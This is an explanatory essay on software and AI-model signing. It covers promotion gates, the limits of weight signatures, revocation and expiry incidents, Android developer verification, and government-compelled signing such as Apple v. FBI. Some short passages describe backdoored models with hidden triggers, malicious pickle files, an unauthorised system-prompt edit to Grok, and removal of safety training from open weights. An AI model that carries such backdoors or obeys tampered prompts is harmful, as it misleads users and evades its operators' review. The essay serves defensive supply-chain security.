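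CoSAI describes each of the extra statements as a claim "as attested by" some identity. If a publisher signed a false test score, the signature would show who made the claim and let users hold the publisher accountable later, but it would not be evidence that the score is correct.

### Checks before a model enters service

To use these signatures, a company has to enforce the check on its own servers. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an early tool for doing this in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. An administrator specifies the model's location and its expected signer. When someone starts a program with a particular label, the tool first runs a small program that verifies the model. If the check fails, the main program does not start.

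A program without the label starts unchecked, so anyone who can start programs without it can avoid the check. Adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the program. The tool also verifies the model only once, before the program starts, so it would miss a later change to the stored files.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a broader check, called a promotion gate, that every model must pass before entering a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) or deployment. The gate examines two sets of signed claims. The training claims cover the data, code, software versions, settings and hardware that produced the model. The release claims identify the model by its hash, name its file format, disclose any custom code, summarise scans and tests, and list the permissions the model needs, such as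 network access.

The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures, and scans the files for malicious code. It can also accept warnings from tools that monitor the running model. It then allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the reason.

Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity, and its format can run code during loading. Python's pickle format can do this, so many publishers prefer safetensors, which stores only the numbers and their labels. The gate scans the files and quarantines the model until someone repackages it safely or supplies the missing evidence. If the company also loads the model in an isolated test environment and sees it try to contact an outside server, the gate can block the model instead of quarantining it.

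The design is sensible, but nobody yet knows how well it works. The four-page paper contains a plan for measurements but no results. Tan and colleagues intend to test the gate against a compromised software package, malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and models with back doors, which misbehave only when given a rare trigger. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one policy fires, and also record the delay and the false alarms on harmless models.

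That coverage figure could make the gate look more useful than it is. If most models arrive unsigned, nearly all of them, malicious or not, will trigger a policy on missing evidence. The number of models that staff must examine by hand, and how often they grant exceptions, would better indicate the gate's value. Tan and colleagues also plan to measure exceptions, and they concede that scanning files cannot reliably find subtle back doors.

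A promotion gate lets the company running a model make the final decision on whether to deploy it. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, built a check that required the publisher's signature but still refused a validly signed model because of its licence. The person who writes the policy can block any model, signed or not, and can admit an altered one by adding its signer to the list of trusted signers. That person therefore controls a chokepoint inside the company, much like the owner of a Linux server who installs their own Secure Boot keys.

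### Changes that leave the weights untouched

Even a perfect check on the weights covers only part of what determines an AI system's answers. A chatbot's serving code adds a system prompt, instructions from the operator that the model receives before the user's question. An operator who replaces "answer neutrally" with "recommend our products" changes the answers without altering the weights file.

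An adapter can change behaviour more deeply. It is a small file of numbers that the serving code combines with the original weights, leaving the original file and its hash unchanged. In a common method called LoRA, the model computes with W + BA instead of W, where W is one of its original tables of weights and B and A are two much smaller tables. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with B of size 4,096 × 8 and A of size 8 × 4,096 can modify all of them using only 65,536 numbers.

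The sampling code then uses the model's scores to choose each next word. Suppose only two words are possible, "no" with a score of 2 and "yes" with a score of 1. The usual formula makes each word's probability proportional to e raised to its score, which gives "no" a probability of 73 percent. If an operator adds 3 to the score for "yes", that word's probability rises from 27 to 88 percent. Filters can also remove or replace an answer after the model has produced it.

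An incident with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed how much a prompt can affect a chatbot's replies. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process for prompts. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person.

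If xAI's account is right, a signature check on the weights would have passed before, during and after the incident. One insider could alter the service without a signing key. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add controls to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

The added review targets the cause most directly, if the server enforces it. xAI could require two employees to sign each prompt and have the server reject any prompt without both signatures. The rule would fail if one employee could also edit the server's code or its list of accepted keys. Publishing prompts on GitHub helps outsiders criticise the official version, but to check which prompt the server is using, they would need attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what the server has loaded.

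OMS could supply the signatures for such a rule because it treats a model as a collection of files. Maruseac says the same software needs almost no changes to sign the instruction files that guide AI agents. A company could also include a system prompt, an adapter and filter settings in the signed collection. Signing would not cover text that the serving code builds for each request, such as search results.

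In a draft submitted to the IETF, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs stored model files but not the answers the models produce. He proposes adding a signature to each answer that ties it to a specific model version and its training data. This would help a user prove later which version a company claimed to have used. A signature tied only to the model version would still not have revealed the change to Grok's prompt, because a prompt can change without the model's version changing.

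### Open weights and users who do not check

A company can make its own servers verify a model's signature, but it can't make people who download the weights do so. OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, so a user can delete that file and the model will still load. Putting the signature inside the weights file would make little difference, because a user can edit the loading program to ignore it.

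Modified copies pose a similar problem. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. CoSAI suggests that whoever modifies a model should add a new signature and extend the record of its history, but somebody who has removed a model's safety training has little reason to do so.

CoSAI also lists detection of unauthorised distribution among the benefits of signing. Signatures can expose a forgery passed off as a publisher's model, but an exact copy on an unauthorised site also passes the check. For altered copies, Cisco's Model Provenance Kit is more useful. It compares features of two models' weights that tend to survive fine-tuning and estimates whether the models share an origin, without needing a signature. It too can only inform people, since it runs after the copy is in circulation.

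The publisher therefore cannot use its signing key to alter copies that people already have or to make anyone install a newer version. Someone who stole the key could pass off an altered model as the publisher's to users who check signatures. Anyone can already do this to users who never check.

Signatures would matter more if PyTorch or Ollama began to refuse unsigned models by default. Their maintainers would have to decide which signers to accept, and a publisher they left out would lose the many users who never change the defaults.

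## Blocking software by refusing, revoking or expiring signatures

Phone and PC makers already have the kind of power over ordinary software that the maintainers of PyTorch or Ollama would gain over models. A maker can refuse to sign a new release, revoke a signature or certificate it has issued, or let a certificate expire without replacing it. Refusal leaves installed copies running but cuts them off from updates. Revocation can also stop installed copies, if the device receives notice of it. Expiry requires no decision, so a company can block software by accident if it forgets to renew a certificate.

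Refusing, revoking or expiring signatures matters for software that runs on other people's machines. An operator running an AI service on its own servers can switch the service off directly, and sometimes does so on a government's orders.

### Refusing to sign: the Microsoft suspensions of 2026

A driver in the Windows kernel can take over the whole machine, so current versions of Windows normally load a new kernel driver only if Microsoft has signed it. The developer joins the Windows Hardware Program, signs the driver with its own certificate to identify itself, and uploads it through an online account. Microsoft then adds the signature that Windows requires. A developer without a working account can still sign drivers with its own key, but Windows won't accept that signature alone.

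Microsoft began a new round of identity checks on these accounts on 16 October 2025. *Action Required* (NatachaC, 2025), a notice on Microsoft's developer site, told partners who had not completed verification since April 2024 to do so within 30 days of receiving a request. Each account's main contact needed a government ID in their own name and an individual work email address. Microsoft would suspend partners who failed verification or missed the deadline.

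According to CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Bans Developer Accounts of High-Profile Open-Source Projects*, the suspensions affected at least four well-known tools: VeraCrypt, which encrypts disks; WireGuard and Windscribe, which provide virtual private networks; and MemTest86, which tests memory. Their developers could still update the Mac and Linux versions, and copies already installed on Windows kept working.

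According to CyberInsider, VeraCrypt's developer, Mounir Idrassi, lost the Microsoft account he had used to sign the software's Windows drivers and bootloader in mid-January 2026. Microsoft's message read, "There are no appeals available, we have closed your application." Idrassi tried to contact Microsoft through several channels, received only automated replies, and went public at the end of March.

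Jason Donenfeld, who created WireGuard, discovered that his account was suspended when he submitted a new driver for WireGuard's first major Windows release in about four years. heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard* reports that he completed the identity check immediately but still had to appeal. Appealing required a support ticket, which he could not open from a suspended account. He got around this through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and then learned that the appeal could take up to 60 days. Donenfeld asked what he would have done if attackers had been exploiting a critical flaw in WireGuard at the time.

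Windscribe had held a verified account for more than eight years and spent over a month seeking help, according to It's FOSS's *Microsoft Locked Out VeraCrypt, WireGuard, and Windscribe from Pushing Windows Updates*.

Microsoft and the developers disagree about whether the developers were warned. In Windows Central's *Not every 'WTF micro$oft' moment is a slam dunk*, Pavan Davuluri, who runs Microsoft's Windows division, says the company used emails, banners and reminders. His colleague Scott Hanselman said that "sometimes it's just check emails and verify your accounts." The developers say they received no notice. heise online suggests that people who write only software may have ignored messages about a "hardware" program. That could explain some cases but not all of them, because Tom's Guide's *Windscribe and WireGuard have Microsoft developer accounts frozen in surprise verification mix-up*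 reports that at least one affected developer had already completed the verification.

Publicity ended the best-known cases quickly. Donenfeld mentioned his suspension on the discussion site Hacker News and then on X, and Microsoft unblocked his account a day later. He blamed bureaucracy and rejected talk of a conspiracy in his 10 April announcement, *WireGuardNT v0.11 and WireGuard for Windows v0.6 Released* (Donenfeld, 2026). Microsoft also contacted Idrassi and promised to restore his account.

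On 13 April, Microsoft added a temporary fast route to reinstatement for other suspended developers. They had to open a support case, explain why they needed access and still pass every check, according to Windows Central's *The fastest path towards reinstatement*. Friedler (2026) still reported a problem in June, describing in *Hardware Developer Program dashboard "Access restricted"* a deactivated account whose identity status was "Authorized".

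Developers could also regain access without publicity. One who commented under Microsoft's original notice was locked out in January and regained access after five days of dealing with support. The wait therefore varied from days to months, and developers could not know in advance how long theirs would be.

Microsoft had found nothing wrong with the blocked software. Because it doubted who owned an account, it signed no fixes from that account, even for people who already trusted the product. Microsoft could have kept signing updates to existing drivers while it reviewed the developer's identity. This would have spared users a long delay, but an impostor who had taken over the account could also have kept submitting drivers during the review.

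Developers who use Apple's platforms face a similar risk. In *Account suspended due to automated 14-day timeout during address verification*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer reports uploading the requested documents on the first day. Apple had not finished reviewing them when the 14-day deadline passed, and its system suspended the account and disabled certificate creation. This is one person's account, but it describes the same flaw, a timer that keeps running against the developer while the company reviews the documents.

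### How Apple retires old versions of iOS

Microsoft's signature on a driver keeps working after Microsoft closes the developer's account. Apple has tighter control over iOS because its server approves each installation separately. Apple can therefore stop approving a version that it approved for millions of phones last week.

Apple usually stops approving an old version of iOS within a few weeks of releasing its replacement. A phone already running the old version still starts, because it stored the approval when that version was installed. But if the owner erases the phone and reinstalls the system, the phone has to use a version that Apple still approves, normally the newest.

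Apple can compel an owner to take a new release by blocking the old one. If the new version removes a feature, owners can keep the feature for a while by declining the update, but they will lose it if a fault forces them to reinstall. Some owners once saved Apple's signed answers to reinstall an old version later. Apple stopped this by adding the nonce to each request.

If Apple stops signing an old version too soon, users can be stuck with a faulty update. In September 2014, Apple withdrew iOS 8.0.1 about an hour after its release because it had disabled mobile service on some new iPhones. Owners could go back to iOS 8.0 because Apple was still signing it. Otherwise, they would have had to wait for the repaired version, which came out the next day.

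### Revocation and the choice to fail open or closed

To revoke a certificate, the authority that issued it publishes a signed statement that nobody should accept it any longer. Devices commonly learn of this either by downloading a certificate revocation list, which contains the serial numbers of all the revoked certificates, or by using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask a server about one certificate. The server signs its answer, which is "good", "revoked" or "unknown". A downloaded list may be days old. An OCSP answer is more current, but the request can reveal to the authority which developer's software someone is opening.

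A device that checks whether a certificate has been revoked sometimes gets no answer, because it is offline or the server is down. A device that *fails open* accepts the certificate anyway, so an attacker who can interrupt the connection can keep using a revoked certificate. A device that *fails closed* refuses the software until it gets an answer, so an outage can stop people from using programs that nobody has revoked. Failing closed also gives the authority more power, since it can block software by not answering.

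On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, apps on many Macs took minutes to open because Apple's status server was very slow. Macs fail open when they can't reach the server, but it was still reachable, so they kept waiting. Disconnecting from the internet solved the problem because the check then failed immediately. A short time limit on the check would have helped more than the choice between failing open and failing closed.

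PC firmware usually has no internet connection when it checks a boot program, so UEFI Secure Boot relies on a deny list (the DBX) stored on the machine. Microsoft signs additions to the list, Windows delivers them, and the firmware checks the signature before storing them.

Many PCs reserve only about 32 kilobytes for the list, and the entries for the BootHole flaw took up about 10. Linux developers responded by giving boot programs generation numbers, so that one short rule can block every generation below a chosen number. Such a rule can block too much. In August 2024, Microsoft sent one to Windows PCs and tried to skip those that also had Linux installed, but it failed to recognise some of them, and their Linux systems would no longer start with Secure Boot on.

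BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023, used old, validly signed Windows boot programs to get past Secure Boot. Revoking those programs would protect PCs but also disable recovery disks and backups that contained them. Microsoft therefore introduced the revocation in stages, which left many PCs exposed for longer.

### Apple's revocation of Facebook's certificate

Apple gives companies enterprise certificates to let them sign apps for their own employees without going through the App Store. Facebook used its certificate to distribute an app called Facebook Research to the public. Facebook paid users aged 13 to 35 up to 20 dollars a month for access to nearly all the internet traffic on their phones.

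The news site TechCrunch exposed the project on 29 January 2019, and Apple revoked the certificate the next day. Facebook had used the same certificate for its internal apps, so those stopped working too, including employees' test versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger and apps for company transport and lunch menus. The public Facebook app kept working because it came through the App Store under a different signature. Apple restored Facebook's access on 31 January. It also briefly revoked Google's enterprise certificate over a similar research app.

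Apple had a strong reason to stop the research app, which broke the terms of the enterprise program. But revoking a certificate affects everything signed under it, so the action harmed Facebook far more than losing one app would have. Revocation also gave Apple a way to put pressure on a large company within hours and without going to court. With a separate certificate for each app, Apple could have blocked only the research app, though it could still have revoked all the certificates.

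### Expiry, timestamps and the Firefox failure

A certificate's expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but it also affects legitimate signatures. Without an exception, a program signed in 2025 would stop passing its check when the certificate expired in 2026, even if nothing had gone wrong.

A timestamped signature can remain valid after its certificate expires. The developer sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. The verifier can then check whether the certificate was valid when the developer signed the program, instead of whether it is valid now.

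Timestamps also make revocation more precise. Suppose a certificate is valid throughout 2026, a thief copies the key on 1 March, and the developer notices on 20 March. The certificate authority can revoke the certificate as of 1 March. A program timestamped in February still passes, while malware that the thief timestamped on 5 March fails. The developer's own release of 10 March also fails, because the verifier can't tell whether the developer or the thief signed it, so the developer has to sign it again with a new key. The thief can't get around this by leaving out the timestamp, because the verifier would then use the current date.

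Mozilla requires a signature on every add-on for its Firefox browser, and it had signed them all under one intermediate certificate, which linked the individual signatures to the root. Firefox checked add-on certificates against the current date, and the intermediate certificate expired on 4 May 2019. Firefox rechecked installed add-ons about once a day, so over the following hours it disabled ad blockers, password managers and other add-ons for users around the world. In Tor Browser, a privacy browser based on Firefox, the failure disabled NoScript, which blocks potentially dangerous scripts.

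Mozilla issued a new intermediate certificate because re-signing and delivering thousands of add-ons would have taken too long. The certificate had the same name and public key as the old one but a later expiry date, which made the existing signatures valid again. Mozilla first sent it through a system for running experiments in users' browsers, which reached only people who had that feature turned on, and then released a full browser update on 5 May.

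Mozilla blocked the add-ons by accident. It missed the renewal of a single certificate that every add-on's signature depended on, and the signature check was designed to block any add-on it could not verify. Users of the standard version had no supported way to turn off the signature requirement while they waited for a fix. Some designers want to use expiry on purpose, as in proposals for AI chips that stop working unless someone renews their licences.

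### The Secure Boot certificates that expired in 2026

A much larger set of certificates expired in 2026 with less immediate effect. Microsoft issued three Secure Boot certificates in 2011, and Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) gives their expiry dates.

| Certificate | End date | What it authorises |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allow and deny lists |
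| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June 2026 | Boot programs from other companies, including Linux's Shim |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October 2026 | Windows' own boot program |

PCs without the 2023 replacement certificates keep starting. Their firmware generally ignores expiry dates, since a PC's clock can be wrong and a check that depended on it could make the machine unusable. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) describes a "degraded security state" in which the PC runs normally but receives no new protection for the early stages of startup. For example, a PC that trusts only the 2011 Key Exchange Key can't accept additions to the deny list signed with the new one, so a future bootkit like BlackLotus could keep working on it.

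In July, Microsoft said it would continue to install the new certificates for months, so PCs that missed the date could still receive them. PCs running versions of Windows that no longer receive updates will not get the certificates unless the owner has enrolled in Microsoft's extended support program.

CyberInsider warned in the spring that VeraCrypt's existing signatures might expire in late June and cause startup failures. That warning conflicts with Microsoft's statements about old PCs, but new PCs can have a different problem. If a manufacturer installs only the 2023 certificates, the firmware will refuse a boot program signed only under a 2011 certificate. The owner of a new Lenovo laptop reported this problem with VeraCrypt's bootloader.

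Microsoft's next certificate expiry will be stricter, because PCs without the replacement certificates will lose access to Windows Update. *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the certificates Windows uses to recognise Microsoft's update servers expire on 17 May or 19 June 2027, depending on the Windows version. Owners of supported versions can restore access by installing the required update manually. Companies that distribute updates through their own Windows servers are not affected.

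### Google's verification of Android developers

Android developers create their own signing keys, and Android has traditionally used the signature mainly to confirm that an update comes from whoever signed the installed version. A device owner could therefore install an app from a website (known as sideloading) without Google knowing who developed it.

Google's developer verification, announced in August 2025, adds a central register. Developers prove their identity and link each app's name to the key that signs it. During installation, a system service checks the register on certified Android devices (those Google has approved to run its own apps). Google can block an app by refusing or withdrawing its registration, without signing the app or holding the developer's key.

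Google says the scheme will make it harder for criminals to spread harmful apps anonymously. The rules first took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, which have high rates of app scams according to Geo News' *Google confirms timeline for android developer verification* (2026). By June, Google had registered more than 99 percent of apps on its Play store, as Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* (2026) reports, so most users will notice little change.

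People can still install unregistered apps by connecting the phone to a computer and using a developer tool called adb, or by using what Google calls the advanced flow. Keverenge (2026) describes the steps in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*.

1. The owner turns on the option in the phone's developer settings and confirms their identity to the phone.
2. The owner restarts the phone.
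3. The owner waits 24 hours.
4. The owner allows apps from unverified developers for seven days or indefinitely.

The delay targets scams in which a caller pressures someone to install an app immediately. It is a plausible defence, because a restart can interrupt the call and a day gives the victim time to ask someone for advice. The identity check is weaker evidence of safety, because criminals can use stolen documents or pay someone else to register.

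Keep Android Open, a campaign against the scheme, objects that developers must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, show government ID, prove they have their signing key and list all their apps. Some developers, such as those who write tools for dissidents, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Google has exempted students and hobbyists from the fee and the ID requirement, but their apps can reach only 20 devices.

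The campaign also claims that Google will "irrevocably" end people's right to run the software they choose. That is an overstatement while adb and the advanced flow exist, although Google controls both and could restrict them later. Keverenge cites a poll in which 82 percent of respondents called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open, but they were readers of an Android enthusiast site.

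Accounts differ on the scope of the first phase. Keverenge describes a requirement for apps from participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Infobae's *Android comienza a bloquear APK no verificados en varios países* (2026) cites early user reports that the restrictions also affect apps from GitHub and F-Droid, a store for open-source apps. Infobae also notes that even a harmless change to an app requires a new signature, so the modified app no longer matches the original developer's registration.

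Google plans to extend verification worldwide in 2027. *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported in November that the 24-hour wait would also apply worldwide. Fraud figures from the first four countries could show whether the scheme reduces scams, but only if Google or the authorities can separate its effect from that of other anti-fraud measures and count the criminals who switch to methods that need no app.

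## Government orders to write and sign software

Google, Apple and Microsoft decide what they will sign or register, but they have to obey courts and ministers in the countries where they do business. A government that wants altered software on someone's phone may be able to order the signing key's owner to sign it, which is called compelled signing, instead of stealing the key. The best-known attempt came in 2016, when a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. The case ended before the court ruled on Apple's objections. Britain and Australia have since passed laws that let ministers order technical changes directly, usually in secret.

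### The order against Apple in 2016

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife shot and killed 14 people and injured 22 in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The FBI found an iPhone 5C in a car that Farook had used. The phone belonged to his employer, the county health department. A judge had issued a search warrant, and the employer agreed to the search. According to the US Department of Justice's *Government’s Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), the last iCloud backup dated from 19 October, so the phone might contain messages from the six weeks before the attack that existed nowhere else.

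The phone had a four-digit passcode, and a computer could try all 10,000 possible codes in less than a day. Apple's operating system made this impractical by adding longer and longer delays after wrong guesses. It also had an optional setting that made the data permanently unreadable after ten wrong guesses, and the FBI could not tell whether Farook had turned it on.

On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI. *Apple v. FBI*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supported Apple in court, lists the three functions the order required Apple to provide.

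1. Bypass or disable the automatic erasure, whether or not it was on.
2. Let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, by cable or a wireless connection, instead of typing them on the screen.
3. Add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself imposed.

The court suggested that Apple could do this with a signed software file that would run in the phone's temporary memory, leave the stored data unchanged and work only on this phone. Apple could keep the phone and the file on its premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely. The order required Apple to alter software for the FBI, but not to give the FBI a copy of the software or the key.

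### Why the FBI needed Apple's signature

*Declaration of Stacey Perino in Support of Government’s Reply* (2016), written by an FBI engineer, explains why the FBI could not copy the encrypted data and guess the passcode on a faster computer. The phone derives its encryption key from the passcode and a 256-bit number that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. No software can read that number directly, and Apple keeps no record of it. The FBI therefore had to guess the passcode on the phone itself, which ran only code that Apple had signed.

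Much of the code for guessing passcodes already existed. The iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4 had a flaw in the Boot ROM that let them load unsigned software. The FBI and Cellebrite, a company that makes tools for extracting data from phones, both used this flaw to guess passcodes without triggering delays or erasure. Apple fixed the flaw in the iPhone 4S in 2011.

The FBI also tested a publicly available guessing program on newer devices that had already been unlocked and modified to run unsigned code. The program found the passcode of an iPhone 6 Plus without any delays. On an iPad Air 2 with a later version of the operating system, it ran into the delays and would probably have triggered the erasure. The program therefore needed more work before it could be used on Farook's phone, and even a finished version would not have run on that phone without Apple's signature.

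Perino also claimed that the signed file would be useless on any other phone. Apple could tie its signature to the phone's unique identifier, as it already did when approving installations. As an extra precaution, the file could check the phone's identifier and stop if it didn't match.

Apple engineer Erik Neuenschwander disagreed in a statement that Apple (2016) quoted in its reply. Apple makes one operating system for all phones of a given model and adds the identifier only during installation. He said that once the special version existed, Apple or an intruder with enough access would probably need "only minutes" to prepare it for another phone of the same model.

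Both engineers can be right. Perino's claim holds for a thief who steals the finished file but cannot get Apple to sign anything, while Neuenschwander's holds for anyone who can get another signature, including Apple itself under a second court order. Each signed file would work on only one phone, but there would be no technical limit on how many files Apple could sign.

### The arguments under the New York Telephone test

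The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to exercise their powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under the act that required a phone company to help the FBI install a pen register, which records the numbers dialled from a line. Courts that apply the decision consider how closely the company is connected to the case, how much the order burdens the company, and whether its help is necessary.

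The US government (2016) argued that Apple was closely connected to the case because it stays involved with every iPhone after selling it, since the phone refuses any software that Apple has not signed. Apple replied that it neither owned nor possessed the phone and that the crime was over, whereas New York Telephone's own lines were being used for an ongoing crime. Courts had ordered manufacturers to unlock phones before, but only by using methods the companies already had. Apple also warned that the government's theory would connect a manufacturer to its customers' crimes for as long as it kept any contact with the product.

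The government's argument is strong for a locked phone because Apple had ensured that nobody else could supply the software. It would be much weaker against a server maker if the server's owner had installed their own keys. The more control a company has over what a device runs, the more easily a government can argue that the company should use that control on the government's behalf.

Apple estimated the burden at two to four weeks of work for six to ten employees. The government pointed out that Apple had more than 100,000 employees and offered to pay Apple's reasonable costs. It also cited Mountain Bell, a 1980 appeals court decision that made a phone company program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple replied that the phone company had not been required to create a new product, since the programming consisted of a technician typing commands on a teletypewriter and the company already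 used the tracing system for its own purposes.

Apple objected more to the software itself, which it called "GovtOS," than to the amount of work needed to write it. It argued that the software was too dangerous to create because other agencies would demand it and criminals would try to steal it. The government answered that the court should consider only the burden of this order and leave future orders to future judges. It also noted that Apple had for years extracted data from older locked iPhones under court orders, without objecting or asking for payment.

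The government argued that Apple's help was necessary because there was no other way into the phone. Apple had criticised the FBI for having the password to Farook's iCloud account changed, which ruled out one way of getting a fresh backup from the phone. The government replied that the method would have failed anyway. The FBI had found the phone switched off, and in its tests, iPhones that had restarted did not connect to Wi-Fi until someone entered the passcode. Apple said the government had not shown that it had tried every other method, including asking other agencies. The government said the law did not require it to enlist the whole federal government first.

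On 10 March the government told the court it was undisputed that the FBI could not unlock the phone without Apple. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, it asked for a postponement because an outside party had demonstrated a possible method. A week later it reported that it had got into the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not given false testimony, but that one of its technical units asked outside companies for help only shortly before the government went to court. One of those companies had already nearly finished a method. A judge deciding whether only the key holder can help therefore has to rely on the agency's knowledge of what it has tried, which may be incomplete.

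### The New York ruling and what stayed undecided

On 29 February 2016, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in New York rejected a similar request to make Apple unlock an iPhone in a drug case. That phone ran iOS 7, from which Apple could extract data with existing tools, so Apple would not have needed to write new software. Orenstein still refused, partly because Congress had considered imposing such duties on companies and had not done so. He thought that reading the All Writs Act to cover them would let courts take over the legislature's work.

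The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) was central to this argument. It requires phone companies to make their networks tappable, but explicitly does not authorise law enforcement agencies to dictate the design of equipment or services. Apple argued in California that Congress had deliberately left out the power the FBI wanted. The government argued that the limit applied only to what agencies could demand under CALEA, not to a judge's powers under another law, and that courts keep their general power unless Congress clearly takes it away.

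If Orenstein was right, the California order was unlawful too, since it demanded much more of Apple. But a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and no higher court reviewed this one. The government withdrew its challenge to the ruling in April after someone gave investigators the passcode. The US District Court for the Central District of California had cancelled the California order at the end of March, in its *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016), without discussing either side's arguments.

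It remains unsettled whether a US court can use the All Writs Act to make a company write and sign software, and whether such an order would violate the First Amendment. Apple argued that code is speech and that the government cannot force it to write code that contradicts its views. The government replied that courts compel speech whenever they make a witness testify. It also said that the order mainly required an act, removing barriers from a phone, that Apple could write the code in any way that worked, and that nobody outside Apple would see it.

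The Electronic Frontier Foundation and 46 technologists argued more narrowly that by signing a file, Apple tells users it stands behind the software, so the order would force Apple to endorse something it considered harmful. This reasonably describes how people interpret a signature, although the phone would have accepted one that Apple made under protest.

### An order for the key itself: Lavabit

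In a footnote to its 10 March filing, the government raised the more drastic possibility of Apple handing over its source code and signing key, which the FBI would need to modify the phone's software itself. The government said it had not asked for them because it thought Apple would find such a request "less palatable", but that this course might mean less work for Apple's programmers if Apple preferred it. Apple called this a threat with "catastrophic security implications".

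An order to hand over the key gives the government much more power than an order to sign one file. When Apple does the signing, it sees each file and can go to court over it. With the key, the FBI could have signed altered software for any iPhone that trusted that key, without Apple or a judge knowing. The government acknowledged this danger in its own filings. Its brief described the source code and signature as "the keys to the kingdom", and Perino quoted Apple's guidance that a signing identity is completely compromised once it leaves the physical control of its authorised users.

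The government supported this possibility by citing a case in which a company had to hand over a key. Lavabit was an encrypted email service run by Ladar Levison, with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to collect data about the communications of one user, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret NSA documents. Lavabit's encryption prevented the FBI from reading this data as it passed over the network, so the government demanded the single private key that protected every user's connection to the site.

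Levison offered to write a program that would collect the data for the one account and send it to the FBI. The government refused, partly because it would have had to rely on him to supply the right data and would not have received it in real time. After the court ordered him to hand over the key, he delivered it as 11 pages of print too small to read easily. The court then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied it in electronic form. He complied after two days and closed the service on 8 August 2013.

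A secrecy order barred Levison from telling his users why he was closing the service. An appeals court upheld the penalties in 2014, mainly because he had not properly raised his legal objections in the lower court. It did not decide whether the government may demand a key that protects every user in order to investigate one person.

Lavabit's key authenticated and encrypted connections to its website and did not sign software, but the case still shows how a court may respond when a company offers narrower help that the government does not trust. A hardware security module (HSM) that never releases its key would offer some protection against a similar order to hand over a signing key, but none against an order to sign a particular file.

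### Technical capability notices in the United Kingdom

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that this can include intercepting messages, interfering with devices and removing "electronic protection" that the company applied. The authorities need a separate warrant before they can use the capability.

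The power to require companies to help interfere with devices looks broad enough to cover signing an altered update for a suspect's phone, although no published ruling has tested this. Before issuing a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must approve it. The company can ask for a review, which involves a board of technical experts from industry and government, and can then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. It needs the Home Secretary's permission to reveal that it has received a notice.

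In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice. It concerned iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and in particular Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most of the stored data only on the user's own devices. Apple responded by withdrawing the feature in the UK, and said it had never built a back door into its products and never would.

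The dispute is about encryption keys, but it also involves Apple's signing key. When the feature is on, Apple's servers have no key that can unlock the protected data. To get one, Apple would have to send the user's phone altered software that gave up the key, and the phone would accept that software only if Apple had signed it. Apple could instead stop offering the feature, which would affect every British user but would not put hidden code on anyone's phone. Apple could not turn the feature off remotely for existing users, so it said they would have to turn it off themselves.

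Apple brought a claim against the Home Secretary in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal early in 2025. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret. The judges refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (7 April 2025) and published the names of the parties and the subject of the claim. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that Apple still could not legally say whether it had withdrawn the feature because of a notice.

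The tribunal initially avoided the secrecy problem by using "assumed facts", which the parties treat as true for the sake of argument. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* describes the August 2025 version, in which Apple had to maintain the ability to disclose data from its cloud backup service and remove protection "where practicable", for iCloud users anywhere in the world. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had just announced that Britain had dropped its demand for access to Americans' data. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice covering only British users.

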